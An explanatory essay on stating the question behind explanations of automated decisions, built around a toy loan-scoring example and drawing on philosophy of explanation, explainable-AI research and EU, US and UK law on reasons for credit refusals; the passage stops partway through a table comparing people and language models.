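# Stating and Testing the Question an Explanation of an Automated Decision Must Answer

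## Why an explanation needs a stated question

An automated decision is one that a computer program makes, or largely makes, about a person or a case, such as whether to grant a loan, which patient a doctor should see first, or which job applications go on to a human reader. Such a program is usually built around a *model*, a rule that turns facts about the case (its *inputs*) into a result (its *output*). Engineers write some models by hand and obtain others by machine learning, in which an algorithm searches for the rule that best fits past cases. Many models produce a number, the *score*, and the organisation using the model sets a *threshold*, the score at which the decision changes.

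To explain a model's output is to tell someone why the model produced it for that case. The field that builds tools for this, called explainable AI or interpretable machine learning, has produced many methods over the past decade or so. People who use these methods tend to start by asking, "Why did the system decide this?" That question is too short, because people who ask it want to know different things with different true answers, and a method's output doesn't show which of them it addresses. A *stated question* is a record, written beforehand, of what needs explaining, compared with what, for whom, for what use, and how someone will test the answer.

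### A small loan model

Suppose a lender scores applicants on three inputs: income, savings (both in thousands) and whether the applicant has a landline telephone. The formula is

score = income + 2 × savings + 10 if the applicant has a landline

and the lender approves anyone who scores 60 or more. Ana has an income of 40, savings of 4 and no landline, so her score is 40 + 8 + 0 = 48 and the lender refuses her. Ben has the same income, savings of 5 and a landline. He scores 40 + 10 + 10 = 60 and gets his loan with nothing to spare.

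| | Income | Savings | Landline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 4 | no | 48 |
| Ben | 40 | 5 | yes | 60 |
| Average of all applicants | 46 | 5 | 0.4 | 60 |
| Average of approved applicants | 47 | 8 | 0.6 | 69 |

A landline average of 0.4 means that four in ten applicants have a landline. The two rows of averages matter because some explanations compare Ana with other people, and the result depends on which people. The cases used for the comparison are called the *reference group*.

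No real lender would use a model this crude, but its crudeness is useful here because nothing about it is secret or hard to compute. If people still misunderstand each other about why Ana was refused, the model's complexity can't be the cause.

### Six questions in one sentence

When Ana asks "Why was I refused?", she may mean any of these.

1. *Which observations mattered?* The answer is a set of influence scores, one number per input for how far that input moved her score from a reference value, such as the score of the average applicant.
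2. *Which rule or threshold settled the result?* Approval takes 60 points and Ana has 48.
3. *What change would have altered it?* The answer is a counterfactual, a changed version of her application that the model approves. There are many of these, and Ana could bring about only some of them in her own life.
4. *Is a factor a cause or only a predictor?* A landline adds 10 points. Perhaps having one does something to make people repay, or perhaps it merely goes along with whatever does. That is a question about borrowers, and no arithmetic on the formula will settle it.
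5. *Why did a similar case go the other way?* Ben got the loan on the same income. The answer has to come from savings and the landline, where the two applications differ.
6. *What evidence would overturn the answer?* A bank statement might show that the lender recorded Ana's savings wrongly, or a rerun of the model might give a score other than 48.

All the answers can be true and still differ on which factors were important. Ana's income counts against her when she is compared with the average applicant, who earns more, but makes no difference when she is compared with Ben, who earns the same as she does. Someone who asked about Ben and received the influence scores would learn something correct about Ana's income, then wrongly conclude that it mattered in the comparison with Ben. The usefulness of the threshold answer also depends on who asks. An auditor checking that the lender followed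 its own rule needs little else, but Ana, who hopes to reapply, learns only that she fell twelve points short.

The question about causes can be about the lender's model or about what affects repayment. A landline raises the score because the formula adds 10 points for it, but landlines may have no effect on repayment. An explanation can therefore describe the model perfectly without showing what makes people pay their debts. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, observes that everyone wants explanations to be faithful, but few ask whether they should be faithful to the model or to the process in the world that produced its data. He blames this ambiguity for much unproductive debate among researchers.

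### The parts of a why-question

In *The Scientific Image*, Bas van Fraassen (1980) bases his theory of explanation on the idea that an explanation is an answer, and that nobody can judge an answer without knowing the question. He borrows Norwood Russell Hanson's example of a death on the road. A physician would give the cause as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defective brake block, and a civic planner as the tall shrubbery at that turning. Van Fraassen thinks that in a certain sense these answers do not combine into one complete account. The planner holds the bad brakes fixed and maintains that with a clear view the accident need not have happened, while the carriage-builder holds the shrubbery fixed and maintains the same about better brakes.

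On van Fraassen's analysis, three things determine a why-question. The *topic* is the statement that needs explaining, here that the lender refused Ana. The *contrast class* is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The *relevance relation* fixes what sort of thing may count as a reason. He writes the question as a triple,

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

with P the topic, X the contrast class and R the relevance relation. A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Whoever gives it is committed to P being true, to the other members of X being false, to A being true, and to A standing in the relation R to the topic and its contrasts.

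Even in ordinary talk, the right answer to a why-question depends on its contrast class. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a fair answer to the second question but a poor one to the first. Speakers seldom state the alternative they have in mind (the *foil*), and listeners infer it, as Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes. In Ana's case, the class {the lender refused Ana, the lender approved Ana} gives a question about her application alone, while {the lender refused Ana, the lender refused Ben} gives the question about Ben. That second question also presupposes that the lender did not refuse Ben. If the lender had refused him too, the right response would be to correct the question.

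The relevance relation, which is the sort of reason the asker wants, is less familiar. A father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The reply is true but cheeky, because the father wanted to hear that they were expecting company. If the two were rewiring the house and the father feared a short circuit, the same reply would be right. The topic and contrast are the same in both scenes, but the father wants a different sort of reason. Similarly, the answer to "Why did the lender refuse Ana rather than approve her?" can be a term in the formula, the rule that turns 48 points into a refusal, or the lender's grounds for counting landlines at all, depending on the sort of reason wanted.

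Five of the six questions fit this scheme fairly well, differing in their contrast class and relevance relation. The question about overturning evidence fits less easily because it is a question about an answer. Van Fraassen treats the quality of answers separately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, he requires a good answer to be true, to favour the topic over its alternatives, and to compare well with rival answers, which includes not becoming redundant once a rival is known.

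### If anything can count as a reason

The formal theory's weak point is that it puts no restriction on the relevance relation R, as Kitcher and Salmon (1987) noticed in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*. Suppose someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963. Let the contrast class be the dates in 1963 on which he might have died, including the actual one, and let R be astral influence. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets then qualifies as a relevant answer. For any two true statements, one can likewise define a relation under which the first explains the second, so Kitcher and Salmon concluded that on this theory "almost anything can explain almost anything".

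Defenders reply that the critics overlooked an explicit restriction. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, cite the statement in van Fraassen's book that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science first limits which factors can count as relevant, and the interests of the person asking then select among them. Astrology fails at the first stage, so the proper response to the Kennedy question is to reject it. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also thinks the critics misunderstand what context does in the theory.

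The reply rules out astrology, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it now relies mostly on what current science approves. That gives little help where scientists accept a theory but still disagree about whether it explains something. Kitcher and Salmon had raised a related dilemma. If van Fraassen restricts R enough to exclude the absurd cases, they argued, he has to admit that theories have some objective merit beyond fitting the observable facts, which his empiricism forbids. This second difficulty need not concern anyone explaining a loan decision, because whether savings enter Ana's score, and by how much, is an objective fact about the formula, and admitting it doesn't require any view about the aims of science.

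The first difficulty does carry over. Influence on the score, position relative to a threshold and causal effect on repayment are all legitimate relations, and science gives no reason to prefer one of them as *the* meaning of "why". A lender who leaves R open can therefore wait and pick whichever relation gives the least embarrassing answer. Someone has to fix the relation before the answer is given, and it has to be one that an answer can fail to satisfy. Watson's own proposal meets both requirements. He takes the question behind explanation methods to be why a model predicted one outcome rather than another for a given input, and he requires a causal answer. A factor explains the output if setting it to its actual value is enough to produce that output and setting it to some other value would change the output. Anyone with access to the model can check this by running it on an altered case.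 If the lender told Ana that she failed because she applied on a Tuesday, scoring the same application on a Wednesday would still give 48, so the answer would be wrong.

*Explanation from Specification* (2020) also brings van Fraassen's theory into machine learning, but less strictly. It adopts his why-questions and allows the relevance relation to be any kind of reasoning, logical, causal or otherwise, with no notion of truth involved. The paper acknowledges the standard objection that nobody has specified what counts as such a relation. Without limits on the relation, the scheme has no defence against Kitcher and Salmon's argument.

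Some explanation methods in this field have a problem similar to astrology's. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions whose activity appeared to predict the emotions shown. They had run a standard analysis without correcting for the number of comparisons it made. The paper collects similar results from AI research, where several popular families of methods have produced plausible explanations of neural networks whose internal weights were random numbers. Such a network has learned nothing, so a method that still finds an explanation is using a relevance relation that almost any answer can satisfy. Running a method on a randomised network is a simple way to detect this problem.

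### Explanations as statistics

Most of those methods come out of computer science, where researchers usually present a new one as a procedure and say little about the question behind it. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, count this among the field's main failings. They begin with a plain mathematical observation. A statistic, such as a mean or a median, takes something complicated (a set of data, a probability distribution) and boils it down to a few numbers. Explanation algorithms do the same to functions. In their definition a statistic of a function is a mapping

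F(f, D, x) → k numbers

where f is the model, D a probability distribution over possible cases and x the particular case. For the loan model, f is the scoring formula, D describes the pool of applicants and x is Ana's application. The definition takes in SHAP, a popular method that divides the credit for an output among the inputs by a rule from game theory. It takes in the search for the nearest case that gets a different decision. It also takes in the model's error rate and measures of its fairness, which few people would call explanations.

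So being a statistic of a function does not set an explanation apart. Bordt and colleagues also require an *interpretation*, which means that the statistic must put an intuitive concept into formal terms and the link between the two must be clear. Nobody can strictly prove such a link, because the intuitive concept has no formal definition, but there can be good arguments for it. One is that several independent attempts to define the concept turn out to be equivalent, as happened in the 1930s with the notion of a computable function. Another is that a single formula has all the properties that any acceptable definition must have.

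Bordt and colleagues judge that two kinds of explanation method meet this standard. Counterfactual explanations formalise the question "What would need to change to get a different prediction?" Anchors are rules that mark out a region of cases in which the prediction stays the same, and they tie these rules to the idea that similar observations should get the same label. With both methods, a user can tell what the result does not cover. For instance, a counterfactual for Ana might not hold for another applicant. Many simple measures of a whole model, such as error rates and fairness metrics, also meet the standard.

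Feature attribution methods, which produce influence scores, are supposed to show which inputs were important to a prediction, but they fail to do so. Different methods give very different results for the same prediction, so they can't all be formalising the same concept. Users then supply their own meanings. They take a score of zero to show that an input is irrelevant, or a zero for a protected characteristic to show that the model is fair, and neither inference is valid. Bordt and colleagues compare this to the way scientists misread the p-value as the probability that a hypothesis is true, even though the p-value has a precise meaning. Influence scores have no agreed meaning, so users are unlikely to interpret them more accurately.

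The argument from disagreement proves a little less than it may seem to. If ten methods disagree, at most one of them captures "importance", but each might accurately capture some narrower concept. Ana's influence scores differ when she is compared with all applicants and with approved applicants because these comparisons answer different questions. Once the record names the reference group and the exact quantity, it is clear that the scores disagree because they measure different things. The problem is mostly the word "important", which is a reason to state the question rather than give up influence scores.

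*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* develops a similar thought with more machinery. It treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the system and asks the researcher to declare three things: the range of queries that the stand-in must handle, the form it may take, and the measure of error. The quality of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average of D(true answer to q, answer to q according to e)

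where q ranges over the declared queries and D is the chosen measure of error (no longer the pool of applicants). The paper holds that a neural network has no single correct explanation, because the right description depends on the purpose. Fix the three choices, though, and finding the best explanation becomes an objective problem with an answer that anyone can check. The choices may be self-serving, and nothing in the mathematics prevents that, which is why the paper wants researchers to report them. Nor does a stated question guarantee a unique answer. Several incompatible explanations can fit equally well, and an honest report would then give them all. On Bordt and colleagues the paper is friendly but thinks they stop short: descriptive statistics suit questions about what a model does on the cases it meets, whereas a claim that some component carries out some step needs evidence from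 interventions, that is, from setting the component to a value from outside.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, had a language model answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Some 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined an objective for explanation. The percentages are rough, because the model's 88% agreement with the researchers was measured on just 25 hand-checked items, but the gap is large enough that a fair amount of error would not close it. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, which is roughly what one would expect if nobody had written down what the explanation was for.

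### What a legal explanation should be able to answer

Lawyers have had more practice at asking for reasons. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, wrote for a working group of legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists that had looked at when American law demands explanations from people. Who owes an explanation, and when, turned out to vary a great deal (legal duties are a subject of their own). The content varied much less. An explanation should let an observer determine how far a particular input influenced or determined the output, and to do so it should be able to answer at least one of three questions:

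- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or different-looking cases the same one?

These correspond to asking which of Ana's observations mattered, what change would have altered her result, and why Ben fared better. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give each a different use. A list of factors helps confirm that a decision-maker considered the required factors and ignored the prohibited ones. Testing a change helps most when a piece of information has both proper and improper uses. Comparing cases tests consistency. In their example, a bank may properly consider income, and even treat it as decisive, but should not rely on it to different degrees in apparently similar cases.

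A lender that sends Ana a correct list of main factors has met the requirement to answer "at least one" of the three questions, even if she only wanted to know why Ben got his loan. The three questions also leave out the threshold, the difference between causes and predictors, and the evidence that would overturn the answer. Leaving out causes is defensible in court, because a judge can decide whether a lender used a forbidden factor without knowing what causes borrowers to repay. Leaving out the evidence that would overturn the answer is harder to defend. According to the same paper, people demand explanations when they have some reason to suspect an error, and bad inputs are one of the usual reasons. Someone who suspects that a savings figure is wrong needs to know what evidence would show it.

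### A model with nothing hidden

One could object that all this trouble comes from opaque models. Publish the formula, and Ana can work out whatever she likes.

This has some merit. With the formula, Ana can check her own score, try out changes and, if Ben shares his figures, compare the two applications line by line, all without estimating anything. Bordt and colleagues themselves say that one advantage of readable models is that it is often fairly clear which questions can be answered with them.

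They also show the limits of what can be learned from reading a model. Their example is the generalised additive model, which adds up separate contributions from each input. Ana's formula is a very simple one. Reading such a model shows how the prediction would respond to a change in an input, but not whether the model would discriminate against a historically disadvantaged group once in use, because that depends on who applies. Several of Ana's questions also can't be answered from the formula alone. It does not contain the average applicant's savings, so influence scores measured against the average applicant need outside data. It doesn't show whether savings cause repayment, and it gives the same 48 whether or not the lender recorded her savings correctly.

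Even with all those facts, someone would still have to choose which question to answer. Van Fraassen argues that an omniscient being with no particular interests would never ask a why-question, so it would have no explanations in the human sense, only the information to answer any question someone else asked. He therefore rejects the suggestion that such a being would have the complete explanation of everything, of which human explanations are fragments. With a published formula and the applicant data, Ana is in much the same position. She could work out six answers, but she has no indication of which one bears on what she wants to do next.

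The lender could print all six answers and let Ana choose. With three inputs, that would take little work and would probably be better than guessing what she meant. But the lender would have to print each answer with its question. Otherwise, the comparison with Ben looks like advice. He had one thousand more in savings, so Ana might reasonably save one thousand, apply again, and still be well short of 60.

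## Finding out who is asking and what they must be told

A lender can choose among the six questions by asking what the person is about to do and by looking up what the law requires it to tell them. Neither is enough alone, because people seldom say which explanation they need, and a lender can send Ana everything the law requires without telling her what she wanted to know.

### Five people looking at one refusal

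The label "affected person" is too broad to determine which explanation Ana needs, because she may be making any of several decisions. If she is considering disputing the refusal, she needs the figures the lender used and some idea of what evidence would overturn the result. A bank statement showing savings of 10 instead of 4 would be enough, since it would raise her score from 48 to 60. If she plans to apply again, she needs recourse, a change she can make in her own life. If she has talked to Ben and suspects unfair treatment, she needs a matched comparison.

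A front-line user works with a model's output without having built the model. In this case the user is a loan officer who can overrule a refusal, and in a hospital it might be a doctor reading a patient's risk score. The officer has to decide whether to accept the 48. Knowing which observations mattered helps, because the officer may have information about them that the model lacks, for instance that Ana gave up her landline when she bought a mobile. Doctors often must also decide what to do for the patient. For that they need to know whether a factor causes the illness or only predicts it, which an influence score can't show.

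The developer must decide whether to keep the landline term, a decision that concerns the model more than Ana. Landlines may have been associated with repayment only because people who had lived at one address for years tended to have them. If so, the term will mislead the lender once those people switch to mobiles, so the developer needs the answer about causes and predictors. Influence scores for many applicants are also useful, because they can reveal mistakes that a single case would hide.

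An auditor has to decide whether the lender followed its own policy. The one-line threshold answer settles this in Ana's case, and comparing many matched pairs of applicants shows whether savings counted double for everyone. A regulator or court has to decide whether the lender broke a legal duty, so the right question depends on the duty. If the complaint is that the lender used a forbidden factor, a judge will want to know whether changing that factor alone would have changed the result. If the complaint is about false data, the judge needs evidence that would overturn the decision, in a form that an independent party can check.

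### What users ask

All of that comes from thinking about roles, and real users may ask something else. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers and other user-experience practitioners at IBM, whose job is to find out what users ask. Nearly all worked on different AI products. The interviewers showed them cards with typical questions that existing explanation methods can answer. The result was the XAI (explainable AI) Question Bank, which has nine main categories. The right-hand column below roughly matches them to Ana's six questions.

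| Category | What the user wants to know | Nearest of the six questions |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What data did the model learn from? | Overturning evidence, in part |
| Output | What does the result mean, and how should I use it? | None |
| Performance | How often is the system right? | Overturning evidence, in part |
| How | How does the model decide in general? | Rule or threshold |
| Why | Why did this case get this result? | Which observations mattered |
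| Why not | Why not the result I expected? | What change would have altered it, or why a similar case differed |
| What if | What would happen if this input changed? | What change would have altered it |
| How to be that | What must change to get the other result? | What change would have altered it |
| How to still be this | What could change without altering the result? | Rule or threshold |

The interviews produced 170 user questions, and the categories covered 124 of them. Liao and her co-authors set aside 22 of the other 46 as specific to one product. The remaining 24 gave them five new forms of question, including how the system changes over time and what other people have experienced with it.

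No category in the question bank covers whether a factor is a cause or only a predictor. One interviewee, a designer, came close to raising this question. The designer explained that users of a supply-chain tool need to know why the system expects a delivery to be late, because they can do nothing about the weather but might fix a smaller problem with a phone call. That question is about deliveries, and the bank, which started from what explanation methods could already do, does not include it.

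The practitioners often ranked "why" and "why not" at the top, but complained that the available methods answered only "why". A designer working on clothing sales had a tool that attributed a poor forecast to the trousers being boot cut, but it couldn't show her whether a skinny cut would have done better. Questions about changing the result ranked low, with only three examples in all the interviews.

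Ana may still care about changing her result. Liao and colleagues heard from designers rather than users, all at one company, and the products mostly supported analysts, doctors and other people at work. Someone who forecasts trouser sales has less reason to ask "what must I change?" than someone whose loan application has just failed. The researchers also point out that people may not ask for a kind of explanation they have never seen. The study does show fairly well how much questions vary with the user's role and motive, the stakes, the type of data and the moment, since people ask different things when they first adopt a system and when it surprises them.

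### From a question to a method

A year later, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, turned the question bank into a design procedure. Designers first collect questions from users, and ask why they want to know and what a good answer to each would look like. They group the questions and choose which groups to address first. With engineers, they then choose explanation methods for each group, using a guide that matches questions to techniques. Finally, they build a design, check it against what users said they needed, and revise it.

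They tried this on a model that predicted which patients were at risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay. Nine doctors and research nurses each produced between 3 and 12 questions, for a total of 54. The follow-up about motives was useful. One participant with long experience of AI systems asked which model the team had used and why they had chosen it. She wanted to know when to trust her own clinical experience over the prediction, but her question alone sounds like a request for technical detail.

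The same participant also asked whether she could adjust a patient's care. The team filed this under "how to be that", meaning how to reach a lower risk, and the guide recommends counterfactual methods for that category. These methods find changes that would alter the model's prediction, but she wanted to alter the patient's risk. If the model has learned that frequent pharmacy visits go with hospital stays, fewer visits would lower the prediction but might make the patient worse. A process that begins with users' own words can still match a question about causes to a method that only explains predictions, and the users would be unlikely to notice.

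Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, sort people by their knowledge of the field, their knowledge of the technology and their goal. They distinguish developers, operators (doctors, bankers), validators (auditors, compliance officers) and subjects (patients, customers), and they allow one person to hold several of these roles. They assign influence scores to developers and validators, and counterfactuals to operators, validators and subjects. This is a sensible first guess, but they illustrate it with an imagined case and no users have tested it. It also matches methods to groups without considering what each person is asking. Ana, as a subject, would receive a counterfactual, which assumes her recorded savings are correct, even if her complaint was that the lender had recorded them wrongly.

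An explanation can suit both the person and the question and still mislead. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a 32-year-old whose bank tells her that she would get a loan if she had $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000. She sets out to save the difference over two years, assuming that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and that saving more than $14,000 can't hurt. With a complicated model, either assumption may be false even though the bank's statement was correct when it was made. Both would hold for Ana, because her formula has no age term and more savings always help, but an applicant who hasn't seen the formula can't know that. Günther and colleagues want providers to attach a card to each explanation, stating what the reader may and may not conclude from it.

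### What European law makes a company explain

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people subject to fully automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what that phrase requires. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, despite the refusal.

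An Austrian court found that the company had broken the law. A second court, in Vienna, then had to work out what the company must hand over, and it appointed an expert. The expert's minimum list was long:

- the personal data that went into the score;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value the company gave CK on each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

So that CK could check these, the expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers.

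The CJEU disagreed, holding that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. According to the CJEU's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how.

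The judges also suggested that, for profiling like this, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. In Ana's case, the lender might write that she would have been approved with savings of 10 instead of 4. This answers the question of what change would have altered the result. The judges treated it as one acceptable way to explain, but they didn't require a counterfactual in every case or say that the change must be one the person could make.

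The right is meant to let people comment on a decision and contest it, so they need evidence that could overturn it. The CJEU held that checking whether the company's data are correct falls under a separate right in the same article, the right to see one's data. Ana would benefit from using both rights, because an explanation of how the lender used her savings figure would not by itself reveal that the figure was wrong.

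The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider, the firm that develops a system, to make it transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation or professional using it, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A doctor with a heart-disease model, one of Günther and colleagues' examples, could be such a deployer. A refused loan applicant, another of their examples, could turn to Article 86, which gives a person whom a decision significantly and adversely affects the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (RGPD, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*).

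The first of these is whether the model or a person decided, a question missing from Ana's six. The second could be almost any of her six. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC wants to narrow the second by purpose, insisting that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge the decision effectively. On that reading, influence scores without the underlying data would seldom be enough.

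The dates changed in the summer of 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 came into force on 27 July, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports, and its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site, leaves the wording of Articles 13 and 86 alone but moves the timetable:

| | Audience | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13, uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
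| Article 13, AI in products covered by Annex I | Deployer | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86, most Annex III uses | Affected person | 2 August 2026 |

The last row is less certain than it looks. The European Commission's *Article 86* places the article in Chapter IX, which legislators did not postpone. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a credit model as high-risk start in December 2027, so a lender could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until then. Systems already in use before that date stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Article 86 also doesn't apply where other EU law already grants the same right, so the GDPR will usually still govern a fully automated refusal. If people wrote Ana's formula by hand, it probably isn't an AI system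 under the Act.

### The American duty to give reasons

The United States has no general right to an explanation, but since the 1970s lenders there have owed reasons to the applicants they turn down. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must either give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her of her right to ask for them. Regulation B expressly states that failure to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason.

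The threshold answer is true, but the lender may not lawfully give it as the only reason. Every refused applicant scored below 60, so Ana learns nothing about her own application from "your score was too low". She couldn't use it to spot an error or a forbidden factor, or to decide what to work on. Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must also be factors the lender actually scored. The lender may not drop a principal reason because applicants will find it odd, so it has to tell Ana if her missing landline was a principal reason for the refusal.

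Under the commentary, a lender may choose the reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those who only just passed. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar. The two methods can rank Ana's reasons differently. Compared with the average applicant, she lost 6 points on income, 4 on the landline and 2 on savings. If those who only just pass resemble Ben, then compared with them she lost 10 points on the landline, 2 on savings and none on income.

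A lender using the first method could therefore send this notice: "Principal reasons for refusal: insufficient income; no landline telephone." It would very likely satisfy Regulation B, but it would mislead Ana about Ben, who earns the same as she does. If she wanted to reapply, it would point her to income without giving the 52 she needs to pass on income alone or the income figure the lender had on file. The lender has answered the question about which observations mattered, using all applicants as the reference group, but hasn't told her that.

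This duty has remained in force during a period of deregulation. In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, withdrew dozens of guidance documents, but the rule against "score too low" notices is part of the regulation and doesn't depend on guidance. In November 2025 the Bureau proposed changes to the regulation, including a narrower treatment of indirect discrimination, but none to the section on reasons.

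### The British list

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces it. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* is guidance for organisations, and it divides explanations into six types:

- *rationale*, the reasons for the decision in plain language;
- *responsibility*, who runs the system and whom to contact for a human review;
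- *data*, what information went into the decision;
- *fairness*, what the organisation did to avoid bias, and whether it treated this person equitably;
- *safety and performance*, how accurate and reliable the system is;
- *impact*, what effects it may have on the person and on society.

Each type of explanation has a process side, which covers how the organisation built and governs the system, and an outcome side, which covers the particular decision. The ICO tells organisations to consider whether they are writing for staff, affected people or auditors, and it doesn't expect every recipient to need every type.

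The data explanation would help Ana find a wrong savings figure, and the outcome side of fairness comes close to her question about Ben. The responsibility explanation goes beyond her six questions, but it may be what she needs most, because once she has found a mistake she has to know whom to call. The rationale explanation is less helpful because the ICO gives it two purposes, challenging a decision and changing one's behaviour to get a better result next time. Ana would need different facts for each, so a lender could write a good rationale for one purpose when she needed it for the other.

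The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which became law on 19 June 2025, changed the law around this guidance. It gives organisations more freedom to make fully automated decisions, but people keep the right to get information about such a decision, obtain human intervention and contest it. The ICO confirms that all the Act's changes to data protection law are now in force.

### Where legal and technical explanations part

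CK's case is good evidence that lawyers and engineers want different things. The Vienna court's expert listed what someone would need to recompute the score. The CJEU wanted an explanation CK could understand and challenge, and it ruled that a complex formula was not enough. An engineer, in turn, can't program "the main elements of the decision" until someone chooses a reference group and a measure. One could conclude that explanation methods are irrelevant to law and that legal explanations are too vague to test.

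Where lawmakers or judges have been specific about the question, engineers can answer it. The CJEU's suggestion about varying a person's data describes a counterfactual, a standard technical method. The two procedures in the American commentary compute influence scores relative to a named reference group, and they are older than most current methods. Günther and colleagues argue similarly that, under the AI Act, a provider can work out mathematically how far an explanation holds and then explain the result plainly to the person who has to rely on it.

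Translation doesn't let the person check whether an explanation is true, which is why the expert's list was so long. Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK information that she could understand but that contradicted the assessment behind her refusal. The Vienna court worried that companies could supply false explanations if nobody could verify them. The CJEU partly addressed this problem. A company that invokes trade secrets or other people's privacy must give the disputed material to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Member states may not rule out access in advance for every case that involves a trade secret.

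A lender that takes both demands seriously will therefore give Ana a short explanation of the refusal that she can use, keep the full calculation for whoever has to check it, and make sure that the explanation follows from the calculation. The formula in her case has only three terms, so it isn't the kind of complex formula the CJEU objected to, and the explanation and the calculation could fit on one sheet of paper.

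## Writing the question down

Once a lender knows who is asking and why, it can write the question down before it computes anything. The record has nine fields: the output to explain, the foil, the reference group, which inputs may vary and how, whether the explanation covers one case or many, the audience and how it will use the explanation, the claim, the test, and the result that would count as failure. If the lender leaves a field blank, it will be filled by a software default or the reader's guess.

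### The output and the cases

Ana's refusal involves at least three outputs: her score of 48, the decision to refuse her, and the outcome the lender wants to forecast, which is whether she would repay. An input can matter to one of these and not to another. Adding a landline alone would raise Ana's score by 10 points to 58, but the lender would still refuse her, and the formula can't show whether a landline matters to repayment. If the record just has "explain Ana's result", readers will apply the answer to whichever output they had in mind. Machine-learning models have more outputs to choose from, such as a raw score and the probability calculated from it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, include the choice of output in the first item of their reporting checklist.

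Dhar and colleagues separate methods that explain a single decision from global methods, which describe a model's behaviour across many inputs. Confusing the two misleads people. An applicant who hears that income is the most important factor in the lender's model will assume that her own application was rejected because of her income. An auditor who has read only one applicant's file can't tell whether the lender applied the same rule to everyone else.

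### The foil

When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered, "because that's where the money is". The questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing them, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) use the story in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* to introduce an experiment on how listeners work out the foil, the alternative that follows "rather than", when nobody has stated it.

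The researchers wrote 15 vignettes, three versions each of five scenes, and divided 200 participants among four tasks, about 50 per task. In one vignette, Sally opens a window in a hot room, although turning on the air conditioning would have worked better. The first group read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose from three options what the questioner had meant. The other groups did not see that question. One group chose what could happen next, before learning what Sally did. Another chose the alternative closest to what she did, and the last chose what could have happened instead.

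Across all the options, the share of people who picked a foil correlated at .82 with the share who thought, in hindsight, that it could have happened instead. The correlation was .62 for closeness and .58 for prior expectation. People therefore seem to reconstruct a foil by looking back from the outcome. But the measures overlap a good deal (prior expectation and hindsight correlate at .86), so the experiment separates them less cleanly than the first three correlations suggest.

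It also measures agreement among listeners, since no real questioner could confirm the intended meaning. Besch and Gerstenberg told participants to assume that the questioner knew what they knew. But Ana hasn't seen the formula, and the loan officer doesn't know she has talked to Ben. Because the loan was refused, the officer will probably think of approval as the alternative and miss the question about Ben.

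Four language models did the same tasks, answering each question 50 times. The last column below shows how much of the variation in foil choices is accounted for by each model's own judgments of what could have happened instead.

| | Vignettes where its usual foil matched people's | Variation that hindsight accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| People | n/a | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 of 15 | 31% |
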